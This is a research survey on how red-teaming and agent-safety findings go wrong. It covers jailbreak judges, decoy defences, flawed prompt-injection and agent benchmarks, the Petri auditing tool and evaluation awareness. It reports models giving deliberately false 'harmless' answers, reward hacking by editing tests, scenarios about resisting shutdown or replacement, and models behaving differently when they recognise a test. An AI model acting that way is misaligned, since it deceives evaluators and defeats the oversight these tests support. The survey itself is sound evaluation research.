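Many jailbreaks disguise a request, for instance by encoding it in an unusual way. Souly and colleagues suspected that the disguise also makes the target model worse at answering, which would explain why so many jailbreaks produce useless answers. They tested this with 37 jailbreaks in two experiments that separated a model's ability to answer from its willingness.

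In the first experiment, the researchers applied the jailbreaks to forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse. Dolphin would comply anyway, so any drop in its score had to come from the jailbreaks reducing its ability. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to damage performance the most.

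Some of this pattern may come from counting refusals, again, by searching for refusal phrases, since a confused answer that contains none of them can be counted as willingness. Either way, a low refusal rate is weak evidence that an attack is dangerous.

Some attacks did produce detailed answers. PAIR and a method that uses persuasive arguments were among the most effective. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three models they tested, although taking the highest of 37 scores also favors answers the judge scored too high by mistake.

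### Judges that respond to tone

Later graders tried to distinguish kinds of answer that a yes-or-no verdict treats as the same. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, and added checks of whether an answer is factually accurate and whether its instructions would work. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses a judge that labels each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The researchers counted partly harmful answers as successful attacks, a rule they chose after seeing the judge's results.

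Adding categories doesn't remove the hard cases. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests models that take spoken requests, a judge labelled answers as refused, jailbroken or deflected, where a deflected answer goes off topic and doesn't help. Two people labelled the same answers, which gave 360 comparisons between the judge and a person. In only two of these did one choose "refused" and the other "jailbroken". But in 23 of the 120 comparisons where the judge chose "jailbroken" (19%), the person chose "deflected". The judge agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the language of the request, so people evidently also find it hard to tell whether an answer helps.

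*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language-model judges recognise refusals well but overrate answers such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. One judge scored irrelevant answers, and answers that only repeated the request, higher than harmful answers that began with a refusal, apparently because it gave too much weight to the opening. Judges can also underrate harmful answers, since, as Mu points out, a harmful answer can use entirely neutral language.

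*Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that, when asked for help with hate mail, recommended invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and an envelope addressed to the wrong city. StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and WildGuard all rated the answer harmful, although a person did not. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the researchers have also released 5,000 useless answers that they say most current judges flag.

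### Deliberately false answers

Some harmless answers are harder for a person to spot than nonsense about stamps. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, studied answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate, subtle errors that make them harmless. They found that some leading models tend to give such answers even when they could refuse.

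To measure this preference, the researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and told each model that it couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless at the same time, according to Papernotes' summary of the study. The model had to choose between a false answer, a refusal and real compliance, and then respond accordingly. Many chose the false answer, but even closely related models differed. Grok 3 rarely chose it, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. The researchers tested three explanations, including the type of training and a general tendency to lie, and none accounted for the differences. More capable models weren't clearly more likely to choose it either. Since the instructions offered dishonesty as an option and gave examples of it, the experiment doesn't show how often models answer this way unprompted.

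To test judges, Panfilov and colleagues told models to write answers that looked harmful but had intentional flaws. They removed the refusals and passed the rest to eight judges, including StrongREJECT, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier. The false answers misled all eight, and answers from more capable models misled them more often. Llama Guard did best, but only because it also misses a lot of real harm. Running StrongREJECT on a newer model, GPT-5 mini, did not solve the problem. A judge that sees only the text has to know the subject well enough to find the error, and so does a human annotator.

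The researchers had more success with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values instead of its text. They trained it on statements of the same fact that a model had processed under honest and dishonest instructions. If hₜ is the list of internal values at token t, the score of an answer with T tokens is the average

(1/T) × [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·h_T + b)],

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score suggests dishonesty.

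On three models with about 32 billion parameters, the probe flagged at least 99.6% of the false answers and at most 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests. These figures don't show whether the probe can tell a false harmful answer from a true one, which is what someone checking a red-teaming finding needs to do. A closer test used mathematics problems with a sinister theme, because anyone can check whether the answers are right. On these problems, the probe's F1 score was above 0.75 for large models, but the probe failed on small ones. Its average score was 0.49, about the same as the 0.47 GPT-5 achieved by reading the models' written reasoning.

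The probe also seems to have found something that affects behaviour. On the same kind of problem, one model gave deliberately wrong answers about 52% of the time. Pushing its internal values in the direction the probe associates with dishonesty raised this to 96%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 5%. But the method requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

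### Decoys as a defence

If false answers mislead judges, a defender can use them on purpose. Computer security has long used decoy systems, known as honeypots, to occupy and study attackers. *HoneyRoute* (2026) routes attack traffic to a decoy language model, and *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses several cooperating models to mislead the attacker. Pandey and colleagues instead train the target model to favour useless answers in case its safety training fails.

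Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, worked out why decoys should be effective against automated attackers. Their system checks the target's answers with an ordinary safety filter. When the filter detects harm, the system sends a decoy instead of a refusal. The decoy has three parts:

1. One or two friendly sentences that suggest cooperation.
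2. A passage of about 200 words on the topic, without usable instructions. A program shuffles the words of the request, adds some linking words, and has a language model expand the result into coherent text.
3. A detailed follow-up question, which makes judges score the answer higher.

A refusal is a correct signal to the attacker that an attempt failed, but when the judge accepts a decoy, the attacker treats the failure as a success and may stop there or build its next attempts on it.

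Take the worst case for the defender, where every attempt would draw a harmful answer if the filter didn't stop it. Let d be the share of harmful answers that the filter lets through, m the share of those that the attacker's judge misses, and g the share of decoys that the judge accepts. If the system sends refusals and the judge always recognises them, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

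1 − (1 − d × (1 − m))^N.

With d = 1% and m = 3%, this is 62% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Even a good filter eventually loses. With decoys, the precision of the judge's flags is

d × (1 − m) / [d × (1 − m) + g × (1 − d)].

If g is 71%, precision is only 1.4%. An attacker who can check K flagged answers by hand has at most a 1 − (1 − precision)^K chance of finding a real one, or 6.6% for five checks. More attempts don't raise this limit, because they add decoys in the same proportion. The limit doesn't apply if the attacker can easily check every answer, for instance by trying a stolen password, and Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases.

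One study estimated the error rates of six judge configurations on 500 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. For every request, each judge scored a harmful answer and a decoy ten times each.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT prompt, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.1% | 62.7% |
| StrongREJECT prompt, Llama 4 Scout | 8.5% | 73.8% |
| PAIR prompt, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.3% | 85.2% |
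| HarmBench classifier | 5.4% | 42.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.9% | 98.0% |
| GPTFuzz classifier | 20.6% | 71.5% |

The percentages are average scores, which the researchers treat as probabilities. The figures for missed harm are probably too low, because a harmful answer entered the test only if at least four of the six judges scored it highly. The researchers edited 47 answers until they passed. Llama Guard was the most easily misled judge here, although it had done best against the false answers of Panfilov and colleagues. A judge that resists one kind of decoy may therefore not resist another.

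Soosahabi and Namsani then ran three complete attack programs, each on 50 requests, against Vicuna and a version of Llama 3 altered to suppress refusals. Llama Guard 3 was the filter for both models. After setting aside the decoys, they used two other language models to judge which claimed successes were real and settled disagreements by hand.

| Attack program | Target | With refusals: claimed (real) | With decoys: claimed (real) |
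|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 23 (10) | 48 (0) |
| GPTFuzz | Altered Llama 3 | 22 (10) | 48 (1) |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8 (5) | 43 (0) |
| PAIR | Altered Llama 3 | 12 (5) | 47 (0) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6 (3) | 5 (0) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Altered Llama 3 | 13 (8) | 26 (0) |

With refusals as the defence, 41 of 84 claimed successes in total were real, compared with one of 217 with decoys. Replacing refusals with decoys raised GPTFuzz's measured success rate against Vicuna from 46% to 96%, while its true success rate fell from 20% to zero. A developer who compared the two defences by measured success rate would reject decoys, even though they worked better.

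Decoys protect the model partly because these programs stop at the first success their judge reports. GPTFuzz stopped after about seven attempts on average with decoys, compared with 34 to 38 with refusals. A program that kept going might have found more real weaknesses.

Attackers can also adapt. When the researchers warned PAIR's judge about decoys and required an attack to work in two of three repeats, PAIR reported 37 successes against Vicuna, of which two were real. That is still fewer than the five it had with refusals, but the numbers are small. A vote among the six judges can help the attacker more. Under the strictest voting rule tried, the judges accepted only 8% of decoys and missed 18% of harmful answers. If the filter misses 5% of harmful answers and the attacker can check five flagged answers, the upper limit on the attacker's success is 29% under the most lenient rule and 88%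 under the strictest. The defence therefore needs a good filter and an attacker who cannot easily check many answers.

It also means that when the filter wrongly flags an innocent question, the user gets a misleading answer instead of a clear refusal. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study how this affects users. Some decoys were also actually harmful when the researchers simply asked a model without safety training to write them.

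### Willingness or usable harm

Suppose the bakery's chatbot, which was told to keep the cake recipe secret, gives a user the full recipe but mistakenly lists cinnamon instead of cardamom. If the test is for willingness to reveal the secret, the attack succeeded, because the chatbot tried to disclose it. If the test is for actual disclosure, the finding is spurious, because the user still doesn't know how to make the cake.

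There are good reasons to count a model's willingness to give dangerous instructions as a weakness, even when the instructions are wrong. A later model may get them right, and a developer would want to fix the problem before then. Testers also often lack the expertise to check whether dangerous instructions would work, and they can hardly try them out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counted instructions as harmful even if they would fail.

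Souly and colleagues argue for judging attacks by usable harm because attackers want information they can use. An attack that reliably gets past safety training but leaves the target unable to give a useful answer is a minor threat, and developers who rank attacks by the target's willingness to answer may spend their time on the wrong ones. Measuring usable harm also suits developers who want to know how dangerous a current model is, but a low rate may only mean that the model doesn't know enough yet.

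Deliberate falsehoods complicate the first definition. If the bakery had told its chatbot to give nosy users a false recipe, the cinnamon answer would be what the bakery wanted, and the attack would have failed under either definition. The text is the same whether or not the bakery planned the falsehood, so a judge that reads only the conversation can't tell the two cases apart. When a separate program writes the decoys, the developer can check that program's log. When the model itself has learned to answer falsely, there may be no such record, and the developer has to rely on less certain evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or a probe of its internal activations.

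## Flawed and unrealistic test environments for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by reading email, running programs or paying bills. Testers can't try attacks on somebody's real mailbox or bank account, so they build mock tools, invented files, simulated users and a set of permissions instead. If any of these is wrong, a finding can be false even if the judge is right about what the agent did.

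Four kinds of fault can cause this:

- *Setup errors* are mistakes in configuring the environment. For example, a tester accidentally leaves an administrator's password where the agent can read it.
- *Faulty success checks* record something other than what the tester wants to measure. For example, a check for leaked files searches the agent's messages for a file's name, so it also counts a message in which the agent refuses to send that file.
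- *Unrealistic settings* differ from real use in a way that changes the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent finds a company server that holds only three files, one of them labelled "secret", and treats the task as a puzzle.
- *Scenarios that cause the behaviour* push the agent into the act that the test should detect. For example, a simulated user forbids the agent to change a file and later tells it to do whatever it takes. The agent changes the file, and the test records disobedience.

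### Errors in prompt-injection benchmarks

Several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring) test agents against indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in what the agents read. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues audited three of these benchmarks and corrected two.

The largest error was in Agent Security Bench, where the agent divides each task into two parts and chooses tools for each. The benchmark added an attacker's tool to every selection, whether or not the agent had chosen it, and counted the attack as successful if the agent called that tool. The attack should have had to mislead the agent into choosing the tool. With GPT-4o as the agent and no defence, 73.6% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, only 9.25% succeeded. About seven in eight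 of the original successes therefore depended on the benchmark adding the tool.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Some of the attacker's tools do nothing harmful, and the benchmark counts every call to them as a successful attack.

AgentDojo, another of the three, also measures how often an agent completes the user's task while under attack. In one task the agent has to pay a bill, but the attacker's text replaced the bill's items and amounts, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not pay it correctly. Another task asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a particular person. The check required that person's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sent the right summary and one extra message failed. After the researchers corrected such errors, GPT-4o's completion rate under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, which means the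 original benchmark had exaggerated how much the attacks disrupted the agent's work.

The third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job, so an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect score. On a different benchmark, τ-bench, a filter that detects injected instructions cut the attack success rate from 56% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 52% to 7%, a drop that InjecAgent wouldn't measure.

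Benchmarks with weak attacks can also make an agent look safer than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a defence in which a language model removes suspicious instructions from everything a tool returns. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's usual attacks to zero. The researchers then tried stronger attacks on one part of the benchmark, including some by a language model that had information about the defence and revised its attempts after each failure. Together, these attacks succeeded 30% of the time.

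### Tasks that an idle agent can pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for similar errors in tests of agents' general abilities. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist has a part on how benchmarks report their results and two parts on whether those results are valid:

- *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is supposed to test.
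- *Outcome validity* means that the check reports a success if, and only if, the agent succeeded.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Some of the errors were large:

| Benchmark | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38% of the tasks are impossible on purpose, and leaving the records unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
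| SWE-Lancer, programming | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the input, but not its shape or its layout in memory | Success rate about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Success rate 28 points too low |

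The first two rows show how much an agent could gain by exploiting the error, not how inaccurate any published score is. An agent that tries to solve the tasks honestly may never touch SWE-Lancer's test files. But a search that rewards high scores would favour an agent that does, much as evolution favoured controllers that exploited faults in their simulators.

The τ-bench error can make a weak agent look competent. The agent that does nothing outscored one based on GPT-4o. Suppose another agent scores 50% on 100 tasks, 38 of which are impossible, and passes all 38 simply by failing to change anything. It has then solved only 12 of the 62 possible tasks, or 19%.

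Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. A false success on this benchmark makes an AI system look more dangerous than it is. One check looked for a certain command in the database's log, but the command could appear there even if the database had never run it. This error had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. Another check counted any contact with a forbidden server as a successful attack on the application, although agents could reach that server directly. The researchers suspected an error because agents consistently passed this check in trial runs, and success rates fell by 10% after they blocked the shortcut.

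### A setup error in the hardest cyber range

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range tests whether a model can find and exploit a way into a company network that has no deliberately planted weakness. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the range, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

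OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this extra access among the reasons the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

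The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) still concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, using routes that nobody had planted for them. It described rapid progress since April 2026, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. It also said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

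Much of this can still hold despite the error, because the models did break into the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures also show that the extra access was not enough on its own. It is still uncertain how well the newer models would do from the intended starting point. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the network with the error, and more runs on the same network would not change this.

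A rerun with the error corrected would show how much the head start mattered. If GPT-6.2 Astra again succeeded every time, the institute's conclusion would no longer depend on the error. If it succeeded but needed more time and money than its original median of 15.4 hours and $168, the first test would have made such attacks look too quick and cheap. If it failed, the original result would show only what the model can do once it has the extra access. That would be a different finding, though still a worrying one, since real intruders sometimes steal or buy access. Checking the existing logs would take less work than a rerun, because any run in which the model made no use of the extra access is good evidence as it stands.

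A rerun would not remove the test's other limits. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The test therefore measures what the models can do, but it doesn't show whether the public versions would do the same or whether defenders would stop them in time.

### Petri, a test environment written by a model

People designed Zero Energy in advance, but a language model can also make up an environment during the test. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, called Petri, in October 2025. A Petri test, or *audit*, works like this:

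1. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. One seed asks whether a coding agent will tamper with the program that is about to shut it down.
2. An *auditor* model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user and invents the output of every tool.
3. The target responds, and the auditor decides what happens next. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
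4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

The auditor is both the attacker and most of the test environment. This makes tests easy to create, and the version described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) comes with 181 seeds. But the auditor has to keep the details it invents consistent. If it lists five files in a folder and later shows the contents of a sixth, the target may detect that the folder isn't real.

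A test scenario can also cause the behaviour it is meant to detect. One set of Petri seeds tests for *reward hacking*, here meaning that a coding agent makes a failing test pass by changing the test instead of fixing the code. The user asks the agent not to change the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. If the agent behaves well, the auditor's instructions are to try other wordings. An auditor that keeps trying may in effect give permission. The judge's instructions therefore exclude every case in which the user allowed the change, softened the original instruction or pressured the agent to make the tests pass.

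### What happens when a target recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The suspicion sometimes appears in the model's written reasoning, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which hides weaknesses. It may instead treat the scenario as a story and play the part the story seems to call for, which creates false findings.

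Let r be the share of tests that the target recognises. If it misbehaves at the rate b_test when it recognises a test and b_real when it believes the situation is real, the measured rate is

r × b_test + (1 − r) × b_real.

Suppose the target recognises 60% of tests and misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real:

| Behaviour in recognised tests | Rate in recognised tests | Measured rate |
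|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 0% | 4% |
| Unchanged | 10% | 10% |
| Plays along | 30% | 22% |

In the last row, more than half of the recorded failures would not have happened if the target had believed the scenario. More realistic tests would move all three measured rates towards 10%, raising the first and lowering the last. Researchers have reported changes in both directions. Anthropic found that reducing evaluation awareness made recent Claude models misbehave more, while other researchers have linked lower awareness to less concerning behaviour in other models.

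A model can do harm by playing along with a scenario it thinks is fictional. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a weapon because it takes the conversation for fiction, people can still use them, and attackers can present real requests as fiction. The finding is spurious only if the target acts as it does because it believes the scenario is fake, as when an agent deletes files that it has good reason to think are imaginary but would leave real ones alone.

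### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

Petri 2.0 added a *realism classifier*, a separate model that checks everything the auditor is about to send to the target. If a message looks implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it. Anthropic's researchers also revised the seeds by hand. They added concrete background so that the auditor had less to invent, made opportunities for misbehaviour subtler, and moved them later in the conversation.

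Anthropic distinguished two kinds of cues that can make an agent suspect a test. *Environment-driven* cues come from a poor simulation, such as a user who behaves oddly, tool outputs that contradict each other or bait that is obviously planted. The classifier should remove these. *Task-driven* cues come from the situation itself. An agent with unusual authority, sensitive information and contradictory goals may suspect a test however good the simulation is, but removing those features would remove what the seed is meant to test. The boundary is not always clear, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

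On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 20% of tests would still recognise about 10.5%. The measure includes only suspicion that the target stated. The researchers used this measure to guide their revisions of the seeds, so they may have removed only the cues that models mention. Anthropic expects unstated suspicion to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much.

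The rate of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several became less likely to take drastic action that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read these transcripts and concluded that the bait had become so subtle that some targets missed it. If so, the more realistic test found fewer weaknesses because it no longer tested for them properly. Alternatively, some of the earlier findings may have been spurious, because the targets were responding to an opportunity so convenient that it looked like part of a story. The drop in the rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Transcripts can help by showing whether a target opened the relevant file. If it never did, the test provides no evidence that it would resist the temptation.

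### The effect of real deployment resources

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, let the auditor browse a collection of standing instructions, tool definitions and code taken from real use, and copy or adapt whatever suited the scenario.

They measured the effect with a *realism win rate*. A judge model receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and has to decide which is more realistic. The researchers repeat this with many real transcripts, and the win rate is

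(comparisons in which the judge picks the audit) / (all comparisons).

A judge that could not tell audit transcripts from real ones would pick the audit about half the time, so 50% is a natural goal. The real transcripts came from 25 sessions in which one of the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The main experiment used the reward-hacking seeds, with 50 audits for each version of Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge. The average win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% with the real resources. In its reasoning, the judge was much less likely to call the audits with real resources "too clean" and complained less about unrealistic users, which may explain the higher win rate. But it found slightly more contradictions in the tool outputs, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of than an invented one.

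The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that realism makes no difference, partly because the experiment was small. If the true rate were 20%, for example, the rates in two sets of 50 audits would have to differ by about 16 percentage points to reach significance. Opposite effects could also cancel out if some scenarios made the target more cautious and others led it to play along. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether a situation is real. When they repeated the experiment with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, reward hacking rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

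### How far the win rate can be trusted

In 2026 Achu Menon found that the win rate depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts, because judges tend to rate the second one as more realistic. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 judged that one transcript read like "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but labelled it genuine research when it came second.

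Showing each audit first in half of the comparisons and second in the other half balances this bias, but Menon found that the judges' choices still conflicted with their own ratings. When the same judges rated each transcript separately for realism from 0 to 10, every real transcript had a higher average rating than every audit, which implies that the audits should never win a comparison. In balanced pairs, however, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

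Part of this disagreement may come from how Menon converted the ratings. Averaging three ratings removes some of the random variation that remains in a single comparison by the judge, so an audit that is only slightly less realistic could win some comparisons despite a predicted win rate of zero. But the real transcripts had substantially higher ratings, so chance is a poor explanation for a win rate of 45%. The study used only ten audits and ten real transcripts.

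Separate ratings are also unreliable. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. They checked their main result using both separate ratings and the target's stated suspicion, and both measures indicated that real resources made the audits more realistic. The improvement is therefore more certain than its size. The 32.8% figure is not the chance that a target will believe an audit, because it depends on the judge and on the real transcripts used for comparison.

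### Attempts that did not work

Real resources worked well for coding tasks, where much of the environment consists of files. In ordinary conversations, the user's messages matter more. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make these messages more realistic in audits of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers gave the auditor a tool that wrote messages in the style of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the ideal, but the win rate for whole audits did not improve.

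The judge's reasoning again suggested a cause. It cited unrealistic user behaviour as a clue in 7% of audits with the tool, compared with 21% without it, but it still cited conversations that followed too neat a story and subjects that looked like a test of harmful content. Giving the auditor examples of real users' messages to imitate did not help much either.

Kissane and colleagues also tried a more direct method, in which the auditor went back and rewrote its message whenever the target said it suspected a test. The final versions contained fewer such statements, but the researchers abandoned the approach. Such a method may select for messages that keep the target from mentioning a test, even when the target has recognised it.

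Sometimes the scenario itself makes a test unrealistic. In an audit where the target learns that a new model will soon replace it and can try to prevent this, adding real resources left the win rate near zero. A more detailed and plausible seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding real resources to that seed raised it only to 19.3%.

Better simulation may never remove this kind of suspicion, because real conversations can cause it too. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it consistently judged those with harmful requests the least realistic. In a separate experiment, they sent harmful requests from real WildChat users to Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, and about 1% of the time, each model said it suspected it was being tested.

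This affects how much a recognised test distorts the result. Let s be the share of comparable real conversations that the target mistakes for tests. If it behaves the same way whenever it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour minus the rate in real use is

(r − s) × (b_test − b_real).

If the target is equally suspicious of real and simulated requests, r equals s and the test gives the right answer even though the target often recognises it. If s is 1%, as the target's stated suspicions suggest, and r is 60%, almost the full distortion remains. The true s may be higher, since a model can suspect a test without saying so.

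## How to check a red-teaming finding

Jakobi judged an evolved controller by whether the real robot did its task. Red-teaming findings rarely have such a clear test. Even if a deployed chatbot repeats exactly what it wrote in the experiment, people can disagree about whether the answer is harmful. A check therefore has to cover the grader as well as the test environment. Jakobi saw no reason why engineers in other fields who needed fast simulations could not adapt his techniques, but he was not thinking of programs that grade text. The procedure below extends his ideas to such programs, and some of its steps have much more evidence behind them than others.

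| Step | Evidence from red-teaming |
|---|---|
| 1. State what counts as success | Tested: different criteria and cutoffs gave different success rates |
| 2. List what must stay fixed and what is incidental | None: analogy with robotics only |
| 3. Vary the incidental parts between trials | Analogy only: verdicts do change with the judge's model and prompt, but nobody has shown that redrawing them removes false findings |
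| 4. Replay the attack at the product's own settings | Tested in a few cases, such as GPT-Red's attack on a real vending agent |
| 5. Score the result with a held-out judge | Tested, with results from useful to nearly useless |
| 6. Have people check a sample | Tested |
| 7. Repair the grader after each false finding and rerun the search | Partly tested: repaired judges and benchmarks made fewer errors, but the repeated cycle comes from model checking |

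### A worked example

In the bakery example, the chatbot has to keep the spice-cake recipe secret, and the secret spice is cardamom. An automated attacker makes 10,000 attempts to get it, and a judge flags 3,000 of the answers as disclosures. In one of these attempts, the attacker asks for a bedtime story in which an old baker teaches the recipe to a mouse. The chatbot writes that the baker whispered the secret ingredient and the mouse never forgot it.

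The testers first write down that an attack succeeds only if a customer who reads the answer could name the secret spice. An answer that gives the wrong spice does not count, and neither does one that only shows willingness to tell. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much weight they give to compliance with the request and how much to harmful consequences. The balance can differ within one study. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successes even if the steps would fail, but they counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

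Next, the testers make two lists. The first contains everything that defines the finding and must stay the same: the version of the chatbot, its standing instructions, its temperature setting, any filter on its answers, the secret, and the exact text of the attack. The second contains details the testers chose for convenience, such as the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the name of the invented customer and the other cakes on the mock menu. The lists correspond to Jakobi's base set and implementation aspects. If a real attacker can control a detail, it may belong to the attack. For example, if the chatbot gives the recipe only to customers called Mouse, the name has to move to the first list, because anybody can type it.

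The testers then redraw the incidental details at random for each trial. They give the unchanged flagged story to five judges, each a different model with differently worded instructions. Suppose the story misleads each judge with probability 0.3. If the judges err independently, it misleads all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they all share the error, the false finding survives every time. If even one false finding in ten relies on an error that every available judge makes, and the judges err independently on the rest, about 10.2% of false findings survive all five judges. Adding a hundred more judges would only lower this to 10%.

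Real disclosures can fail the test too. If each judge recognises one with probability 0.9, all five do so only 59% of the time. The testers can accept a finding on fewer votes, but then more false ones get through:

| Votes required | False findings kept | Real findings kept | Precision if one finding in ten is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.24% | 59% | 96% |
| At least four | 3.1% | 92% | 77% |
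| At least three | 16% | 99% | 40% |

These figures assume independent errors, so they overstate how well the test works. If two of the five judges accept the mouse story, that is a good reason to doubt the finding, but it does not explain what went wrong.

The testers now send the same request to the chatbot 100 more times at the product's own settings, with a new mock menu each time. None of the stories contains the word "cardamom", yet the original judge flags 35 of them. A replay can rule out a one-off answer or an unusual setting. Here it shows that the judge repeats its mistake, and a tester who looked only at the verdicts would have taken the 35 flags as confirmation of the finding.

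The held-out judge is a model that was not used in the search or the redraws. The testers mix the story with 20 answers they wrote themselves, ten that reveal the spice and ten that only sound as if they do. Without these answers, they could not tell a careful judge from one that rejects everything. The held-out judge gets 19 of the 20 right and rejects the story.

Two of the bakery's employees then read 200 answers in mixed order without seeing any verdicts. The original judge had flagged 100 of them and passed the other 100. The employees found disclosures in 60 of the flagged answers, and most of the other 40 were stories in which somebody whispers or hints. They also found disclosures in three of the passed answers, including a poem about autumn in which the first letters of the lines spell "cardamom".

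The testers can now repair the judge by telling it the name of the spice, requiring it to quote the passage that gives the secret away, and adding the whispering baker and the poem to its test cases. They re-score all 10,000 stored answers, because the old judge also misjudged answers that nobody has read. Then they run the search again, because the old scores had steered the attacker towards whispering bakers and away from acrostics.

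The new judge will also have faults, and the attacker may find them, so the testers have to check the new findings too. If they used the held-out judge's verdicts to improve the new judge, they need another held-out judge for the next round. They can stop when human reviewers find few enough errors. For example, if reviewers check 60 randomly chosen flags and all are real, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of flags are false.

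### Attacks that need to work only once

Jakobi could discard any controller that worked only under particular conditions, because a robot has to do its task reliably. An attacker, however, may need to succeed only once, so testers who demand that an attack work under every variation will discard real but narrow weaknesses.

Suppose the request for an autumn poem reveals the spice in one answer out of 200. A tester who repeats the request five times, and drops the finding if it doesn't work again, will drop it 97.5% of the time. The tester would need about 600 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing another success. Yet if 100,000 customers sent the request, about 500 would get the secret, and any one of them could publish it.

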